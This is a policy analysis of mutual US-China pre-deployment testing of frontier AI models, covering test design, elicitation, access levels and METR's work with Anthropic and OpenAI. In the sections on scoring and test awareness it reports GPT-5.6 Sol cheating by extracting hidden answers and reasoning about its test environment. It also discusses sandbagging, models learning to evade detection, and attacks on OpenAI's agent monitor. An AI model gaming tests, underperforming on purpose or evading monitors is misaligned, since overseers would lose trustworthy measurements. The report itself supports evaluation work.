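# Mutual pre-deployment model evaluation as a first step toward limits on AI development

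## What mutual evaluation means and why it might come before limits

Mutual pre-deployment evaluation is a proposed arrangement in which rival states let each other test their most capable AI models before those models go into wide use. The most important states here are the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The testers would look for abilities that could cause grave harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Governments would negotiate limits on AI development only after testing had given them some shared evidence of what the models can do and some practice at inspecting them.

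### How companies train, test and release a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The weights start out close to random. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text left out of its training, so a lower loss is better. Researchers call the exponential of this loss perplexity. In the next stage, shaping, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and on tasks where success earns a reward.

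*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), defines large-scale development as work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Because development on this scale needs so much hardware, many proposals for limiting AI start with the chips.

A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it filter users' requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

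Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its release or wide use, while the developer can still hold it back or fix it. Much of this testing measures ordinary quality, but testers use dangerous-capability evaluations to check whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm. For instance, they might have the model attack a simulated company network and see how far it gets. A poor result is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability, may have refused, or may have had bad tools and unclear instructions. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Some developers also set a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of ability that calls for some action, such as stronger safeguards or a delay.

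Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares such testing to the crash tests that cars go through before sale. The comparison captures the purpose, but Singer acknowledges that it is imperfect because AI tests are new, technically complex and mostly unstandardised, and because after a model's release developers update it and users discover abilities that nobody had noticed.

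### Who tests whose models

Most government testing today is domestic. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Alongside this government testing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

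A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, whatever its official name. The American one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Its independence is in some doubt because the White House has had CAISSI officials report informally to one of its own offices, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This may be tolerable for a state that tests its own companies' models, but a foreign government gets at most a report from such testing and has to decide whether to believe it.

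Allies can go further through joint testing, in which several bodies run agreed tests on the same model, whoever owns it. In 2024, for example, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. A wider group of institutes cooperates through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. But being allies does not settle who gets access. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, on the grounds that the companies are American, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

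A government can also test a rival's model without any agreement, provided the model is public. The American institute did so in 2025, when it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights. But Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products miss whatever a state or company runs out of public view, such as a model deployed for cyberattacks. A dishonest developer that hosts its own model might also recognise the testers from their questions or internet addresses and feed them doctored answers. If a model helps with something dangerous, the tester may be unable to tell whether the developer's safeguards were weak or someone later trained them away. Downloading the weights mostly removes the risk of doctored answers, but by then everyone else can download them too, and the test comes too late to affect the release.

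Mutual evaluation differs from all of these because it requires both that the two sides be rivals and that each consent to the other testing its models. In the version considered here, the testing happens before release, so American testers would examine an unreleased Chinese model and Chinese testers would examine an unreleased American one. Their access could be limited, perhaps to sending the model questions and reading its answers. It could also be extensive, as it is for an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a company with access close to an employee's.

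The United States and China have no such arrangement, and the nearest parallel comes from companies. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models. Earlier in 2026 the two nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. The parallel has some force because the companies compete fiercely, but they operate under one government and the models were already public. It would be considerably harder for two rival states to test each other's unreleased models.

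### The kinds of limit that might follow

A development limit is an agreed restriction on building or using more capable AI. Most proposed limits are one of four kinds, which differ in what they restrict.

- A compute cap restricts the amount of calculation that goes into training. Developers may train models with fewer than some agreed number of operations, and no more.
- A capability ceiling restricts what a model may be able to do. A developer may not build a model that scores above an agreed level on an agreed test.
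- A condition for release leaves developers free to build but makes wide use depend on test results. In an example from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test how much a model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk proved unmanageable, they would have to reduce it, and show by further tests that they had, before deploying the model at scale.
- A pause stops development or large-scale deployment altogether, either for a set period or for as long as a model poses risks that nobody can manage.

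These kinds of limits depend on testing to different degrees. A capability ceiling or a condition for release makes no sense without tests. An inspector could check a compute cap without testing the model, by counting chips and operations. A pause might or might not require tests, depending on what triggers and ends it.

Whether a developer has followed a rule is also a separate question from whether the rule works. Baker and colleagues stress this distinction: a state could prove that it had trained a model with fewer operations than the limit allows, and the model could still be dangerous.

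### The problem of order

If the United States and China signed a capability ceiling with no means of checking it, neither could see whether the other was holding back. A side that cheated would gain an advantage and might never be found out. The honest side might not even be much safer because, as Baker and colleagues note, a state that develops AI carefully still faces the hazards of its rival's careless systems, and has weakened its own industry. According to the same paper, the fear of falling behind already appears to have led lawmakers in both countries to back away from more ambitious rules for large-scale AI.

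Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement, and here there is no agreement yet. An inspector who arrives before any limit exists has no violation to look for but still learns how good a rival's model is, and perhaps where it is weak, which looks a lot like spying to the host government.

The suspicion has some basis. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials have defended safety talks with China by arguing that they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An official in Beijing who read that might well conclude that China should say as little as possible. Engineers hope to ease the problem with tools such as the trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs approved code, hides the data from outsiders and can sign a record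 of what ran. A tester might then get a result without seeing the model's weights, though the host would still be disclosing the result.

Limits on AI development seem to require inspection first, but without limits, inspection seems to lack a purpose that both sides accept.

Tests look like the easiest place to start because neither government would have to slow its own companies down or commit itself to a treaty. The work could begin with a single model and a single danger, and either side could withdraw. It would also build on existing work, since Chinese researchers already have their own tests for extreme risks. Singer cites evaluations by Shanghai AI Lab whose results, according to Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, were similar to Anthropic's. And there are some dangers that neither government wants and neither can contain alone, since a criminal anywhere can misuse a model, whichever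 country it comes from.

Mutual evaluation would also give states some of the practice they need to verify limits later. Baker and colleagues argue that whatever rule states choose, much of the work of checking it is establishing which models, data and code a developer really used, so that inspectors can run the tests they want on them. Two states that had learned to do this while little was at stake would have part of what a limit requires. They would still need a way to find out whether either state has undeclared models in an undisclosed data centre, because a shared test covers only the models that a state declares.

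Support for the whole sequence is easy to overstate, because someone can want the two countries to discuss testing without wanting either to open its models to the other, or wanting limits at all. Singer, for example, wants the two governments to start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams, the groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But Singer would have each side withhold its methods for getting models to disclose sensitive data and any specialist knowledge fed into models in fields like biology, and considers a grand bargain to end the competition neither realistic nor desirable.

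The main doubt about testing first is that it may inform rivals without restraining them. A test result has no consequences unless governments have agreed what those should be. Each government might learn how far ahead or behind it is and use that knowledge to speed up its own AI development, and negotiations over limits might never begin. Even in the mature system of nuclear inspection, the International Atomic Energy Agency detects apparent violations but mostly leaves it to states to respond.

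In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), which would mean sharing methods rather than models. After the leaders met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not announce mutual testing or a limit on development. During the talks, Trump had warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls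 for safety cooperation*, 2026).

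## How a dangerous-capability test produces a finding

Suppose American testers spent two weeks with an unreleased Chinese model. Strictly, they could report only how many of the test tasks that version completed with the tools and number of attempts they allowed. To claim that the model would help a criminal or a terrorist, they would have to make a series of further assumptions, and a rival government could reject any of them.

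A dangerous-capability test starts with a threat scenario. Testers choose tasks that represent the threat, try to get the model's best performance on them, score the attempts and compare the scores with a capability threshold. Someone then has to interpret the comparison.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that companies usually write their threat scenarios with specialists, who draw on past cases and projections of what models will be able to do.

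In one possible cyber scenario, a small gang wants to break into a hospital's network and lock its records for ransom. Its members can run other people's software but can't find a way through a defended network, and testers worry that a model could do that for them. Testers can't attack a hospital, so they build an imitation network, cut it off from the internet, leave flaws in it and hide a file at the far end. The model succeeds if it retrieves the file. Cheaper tests, known as capture-the-flag exercises, reduce the task to a puzzle in which the model must find a hidden string of text.

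For biology, the scenario might be a person with no laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous pathogen. Testers have to use stand-ins, such as laboratory exercises that require similar skills but use harmless materials. They can also ask the model written questions about why an experiment went wrong and compare its answers with those of experts. These tests target a bottleneck, a step that specialists believe stops most people. If novices usually fail at practical laboratory work and the model can't help them with it, that obstacle remains.

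This reasoning depends on choosing the right bottleneck. A model that is useless for one step may help with another that nobody thought to test, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that someone could combine two models that each fail alone. The cyber tasks have a similar weakness, since an imitation network may have no defenders watching it. In early 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better tests. It wanted them to have what evaluators call construct validity, meaning that a model's score, whether high or low, matches its real-world performance. It pointed out that even Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems whose hardest items take people days, does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable kind of unknown software flaw.

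### Getting the model's best performance

A language model can't do much in a simulated network until someone connects it to tools. Testers do this with a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands, returns the results and repeats this until the model finishes or runs out of time.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set of tasks, with six attempts at each and around 1,000 in all. Finally, they look for cheating and check whether the model had enough room to work. In theory the runs take about a day, but things break, and the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

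The setup can change the score a great deal. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, when the test's operator used its standard scaffold, and 99.9% when it used an adapter for the provider's system. Testers who had only the standard scaffold would have underestimated the model and might never have known. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but the same error could occur in a test of hacking. The developer usually knows best which setup suits its model, but in an exchange between rivals it would have a reason not to tell the testers.

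Refusals lower scores too. A model that declines to discuss pathogens may know a lot about them, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers therefore keep versions with fewer safety restrictions for testing, sometimes with extra training in the ability of concern. Whether a foreign tester would get such a version depends on the access the two sides negotiate.

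Testers also have to decide how hard to try. They usually try as hard as the adversary in the scenario would, so a scenario involving a hostile intelligence service calls for more work than one involving a lone amateur. But the tools available to amateurs improve, often quickly after a model comes out, and a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with next year's. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a safety margin for this, or treating a result as valid for a limited time. A government that relied on a year-old finding about a rival's model could underestimate what users can now do with it.

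### Uplift trials

In the biological scenario, the danger comes from a novice using a model, but the novice also has the internet. A model that answers hard questions well may add little to what a search engine already provides, or it may add a lot if the novice's main difficulty is knowing which instructions to trust. Researchers use uplift trials to try to measure how much the model adds.

Evaluators recruit people whose background matches the scenario and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same laboratory tasks, with harmless materials, and the same time to complete them. One group can use only ordinary online resources, and the other can also use the model. Graders, who ideally don't know which group each participant was in, record who completed the tasks. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

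Chance is a serious problem in trials of the size researchers can afford. If 8 of 40 people succeed without the model and 12 of another 40 succeed with it, the success rate rises from 20% to 30%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +29 percentage points, so the model might have hindered people slightly or might have more than doubled their success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points, researchers would need nearly 300 people in each group.

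Uplift trials can also overstate the risk, because the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to supply. The Frontier Model Forum still regards realistic simulations of this kind as the most direct measure of risk widely available. But it says they are so expensive that developers may do better to run them periodically, for the field as a whole, than before each release. Periodic trials would not suit an arrangement in which governments want an answer about a particular model within a few weeks.

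### Scores, thresholds and judgement

A model can get credit by exploiting a fault in the test, even when scoring only requires checking whether the model has the file, as in the cyber example. METR (2026) found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

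METR reports its results as a time horizon, which requires some explanation. Its researchers first estimate how long each task in a collection, mostly of software work, takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simplified form, the probability that the model completes a task which takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours should therefore succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

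METR calculated a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. The three estimates differ only because of how cheating was scored, and two governments would need to agree on a scoring rule before either had seen the results.

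Evaluators then compare the score with a threshold. Companies usually describe their thresholds in words, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making a weapon, so someone has to translate the description into a score. One common method uses human experts as the reference point. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level on the key tasks, the developer concludes that expertise remains a bottleneck. This method assumes that someone well short of expert level can't do unacceptable harm, which the test does not check.

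The last step is judgement, which often rests on much more than the score. METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might automate AI research or copy itself and operate out of human control. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, saw no important changes in the model's design or training incentives, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond the previous one. The measurement failed for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores shared by OpenAI that the model could not fully automate AI research. That seems reasonable for a nonprofit with a working relationship with the company. American and Chinese officials would find it much harder to base a conclusion on scores supplied by each other's developers.

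Developers have sometimes treated uncertainty about biological risks as a reason for caution. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that they would help someone create a biological weapon, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A company can take that precaution with its own product, but a government would probably resist holding back a national champion on the grounds that a rival's testers could not rule out a danger.

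### Why failure proves so little

If a model completes a task once, and the testers have checked that it did not cheat, this establishes that it can do the task. The testers can give the host the record, and the host can repeat the run. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a poor scaffold, a refusal, a badly chosen task or bad luck can make a capable model fail.

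The last possibility is easy to calculate. Say a model makes 60 independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

After 60 straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, a run of 60 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The same calculation for other numbers of attempts shows that this upper limit falls slowly as attempts are added.

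| Independent attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still allowed, at 95% confidence | Successes to expect at that rate in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

A tester makes dozens or hundreds of attempts, while users of a popular model may make thousands or millions. If the true success rate is one in a thousand, a tester who makes 60 attempts has a 94% chance of seeing no successes, and an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

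A rare success matters more when a failed attempt is easy to repeat and a success is easy to recognize. The gang in the cyber scenario needs only some computing time to try again and knows at once when it has got in, so a success rate of 1% may be enough. The novice in the laboratory spends time and materials on every attempt and may not be able to tell whether it worked. I therefore expect a small number of attempts with no successes to give less reassurance about hacking than about laboratory work.

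The figure of 5% also assumes that the attempts are independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually aren't. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If testers make six attempts at each of ten tasks, and the attempts at each task nearly always come out the same way, they learn little more from the 60 attempts than from one attempt at each task, and the bound moves back towards 26%. Tasks can also resemble each other. METR (2026) counts about 230 tasks in its collection, from only about 80 families.

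### Tests that run out of range

A test cannot distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Models now improve so fast that they spend little time between those scores.

METR's time-horizon estimates become less precise as models approach the limit of its tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end of the confidence interval was about five times the lower end. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was about eleven times: METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this to the model solving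 nearly all the tasks, which left few failures to show where its ability ended. Understanding AI quotes David Rein, also of METR, as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

In May 2026 METR added an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public page and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview completed two of Anthropic's own three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the company's published results. But with only three tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 9% to 99%.

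METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with these included, GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on a test is slow and expensive. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

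Company tests can also become too easy to measure further gains. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The next model can't score higher, so the test can't show whether it is more dangerous. This also undermines one of the easiest ways to clear a new model, which is to show that it scores no higher than an older one already considered safe.

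The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Open Philanthropy quotes, called this broader shortfall an "evaluation gap". It described existing methods of assessing risk as immature and warned that companies were deploying models faster than anyone could evaluate their risks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons of individual models were much less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times, about as large as the differences between people, would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Two governments could therefore agree fairly easily that models are improving quickly and still disagree about whether a particular model had passed a time horizon of, say, 40 hours.

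Task length in hours is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

High scores can also exaggerate what a model does in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, none of the designs was good enough to use, according to Faisal. A perfect score on a cyber test is still strong evidence of skill at the tasks in the test, but it doesn't establish whether the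 model could carry out a long attack on a real organisation, where it would have to choose its own targets and recover from surprises.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests often look artificial because the instructions are unusually tidy and the network contains little except the route to the hidden file. The model may detect this. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about METR's test environment.

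A model that notices it is being tested may behave differently than usual. This causes the most trouble for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it will exceed its instructions. Tests of ability are somewhat more reliable, because noticing the test doesn't enable a model to break into a network if it doesn't know how. But a model may deliberately perform below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging, either because of something it learned in training or because its developer wanted a low score.

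METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing it, the company would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think traditional pre-deployment testing can determine whether they have, since that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

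## How much access a tester needs

Most outside testers can only send the model questions, some get a little more access, and few get into the developer's internal systems. The main kinds of access fall into five levels, each generally a greater burden on the owner than the one before. A company can skip a level, for instance by opening its records to a tester who has no access to the weights.

### From queries to company records

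At the lowest level of access, the tester uses the model as a paying customer would, with a program that sends questions or tasks to the public version and records the answers. If the model is unreleased, the tester gets the version the company intends to release, with its safeguards on. Testing this version shows what an ordinary user could do with the product. The owner gives up some computing time and risks leaks about release dates and new features. A competitor could also train its own model on the answers, so owners have a reason to limit the number of queries. Without this access, an outsider has to rely on the developer's claims about what the model does.

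When the public version of a model refuses a question, a tester can't tell whether the model could have answered it correctly. Suppose a tester asks it 100 questions about handling dangerous pathogens, and it answers 30 correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 60. Its score without refusals could be anywhere from 30, if it would have got all 60 wrong, to 90, if it would have got them all right. A range that wide is of little use for deciding whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The owner can narrow it by supplying a version that refuses less, which is the second level of access.

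The owner then has to make a version of the model that would help a criminal, and trust the tester to guard it. Attackers also target testers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a kind of password that lets a program query models, and had later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Losing a key to a version without refusals would have been much more serious.

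Some owners also show testers the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before its answer. In the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw notes. These notes can help a tester work out whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because it identified the task as a test, but competitors could also learn from them.

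The third level lets the tester train the model further. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads published ones, can train away the refusals and then add specialist skills. A test of the unmodified model may therefore underestimate what that person could get from it. Further training also helps detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Training on a modest number of correct answers will often bring out the concealed ability, much faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

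Training a model further to test how dangerous it can become takes up the owner's computing time and engineers' time, and leaves a more dangerous version of the model on its servers. The training could also expose the tester's data to the owner, for example if a government laboratory trained a foreign company's model on its best data about pathogens. OpenAI used a less demanding arrangement in 2025 for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI's own staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and METR recommended changes to the experiments.

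At the fourth level, the tester can examine the model's internals, meaning its weights and the patterns of activity they produce as it works. The tester might look for a pattern that appears when the model takes its situation to be a test, suppress that pattern and run the task again. If the score rises sharply, the first score was probably too low. This has a large advantage over reading the model's notes, because it doesn't depend on the model describing its reasoning honestly. But the methods are new, and failing to find such a pattern is only weak evidence that there isn't one. If a tester can copy the weights, the owner puts the whole product at risk. Even a tester who works only on the owner's machines may learn a good deal about how the owner built the model.

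A tester could do all of this and still not know whether the owner has a more capable model that it hasn't declared. To find out, the tester needs the fifth level of access, which covers company records and staff. Records can show which models are in training, how much compute each has used and how they score on internal tests, and staff can explain the figures. This access also lets an outsider examine how a company controls the models it uses itself. METR reported that in 2026 one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which would be useful to a hostile intelligence service.

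### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The best-known exchange between competitors gave testers only the second level of access. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that each company temporarily removed some safety guardrails for the other.

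All six models were already available to the public when the companies tested them, so a bad result couldn't have delayed a release. By the time the companies published their findings in late August, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, which Anthropic's tests did not cover (Engadget, *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*). METR has evaluated models before deployment, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 that September, but it doesn't compete with either developer.

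The two companies were also mostly looking for bad behaviour rather than for dangerous abilities. OpenAI told readers that it had studied the models' propensities and had not modelled threats in full. It tested four things:

- whether Claude put its developer's instructions above a user's;
- whether users could talk it out of its safeguards;
- how often it made things up;
- whether it schemed.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It also tested one set of capabilities, those that a model could use to undermine safety tests and human oversight.

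OpenAI found that Claude was good at following the right instructions and keeping its hidden ones secret. It was worse at resisting users who tried to get round its safeguards, although Crouse finds OpenAI's own models about as weak after allowing for the margins of error. On questions designed to catch models making things up, Claude refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, and when it answered despite being unsure, its accuracy was low. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up, especially when they couldn't search the internet. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than o3 or its own models to comply with malicious requests, including ones about terrorist attacks and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

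This gave both companies something to work on, but a government couldn't have learned from it whether any of the six models could help a novice get past a bottleneck in making a weapon.

In August 2025, after the testing but before the results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. Engadget reported that OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by letting its programmers use Claude while they built new GPT models. The dispute was about commercial use and did not stop publication of the safety results. But two governments would face the same problem, because a tester can also use its access for other purposes, and the model's owner can't easily tell from the queries what the tester intends to do with the answers.

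Anthropic said at the time that it expected closely coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR embedded the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data, including training compute, the benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

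On 15 October, nine weeks into this work, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), describes their access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team and says the company can't veto publication of the risk analysis.

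METR published its findings on 5 November and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain about this and, Bot Mutiny reports, would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its internal version of this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last ratio was lower either because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors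 do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply for Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument treats a model's capability as depending on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Let *c* be the growth rate of compute and *a* the growth rate of efficiency, so that their product grows at *c* + *a*. If that total doubles while *c* stays the same, efficiency has to grow at *c* + 2*a*, which is faster than before by a factor of

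(c + 2a) / a = 2 + c/a

This is always more than 2, and is 2.5 if compute had been growing half as fast as efficiency. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, including about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To discover things 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power, researchers would need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because good ideas become harder to find as research goes on, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance, and if labour mattered less than computing power, researchers would have to speed up even more.

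Testing a single model could not have produced an estimate like this. The estimate would also be extremely valuable to a rival, so Anthropic treated the evidence as sensitive.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

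METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It could also share its highest-level conclusions freely. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and Bot Mutiny lists some of the topics it had to withhold: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusion. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

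Even the full evidence was hard to interpret. METR explains that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have reached a different number from the same documents.

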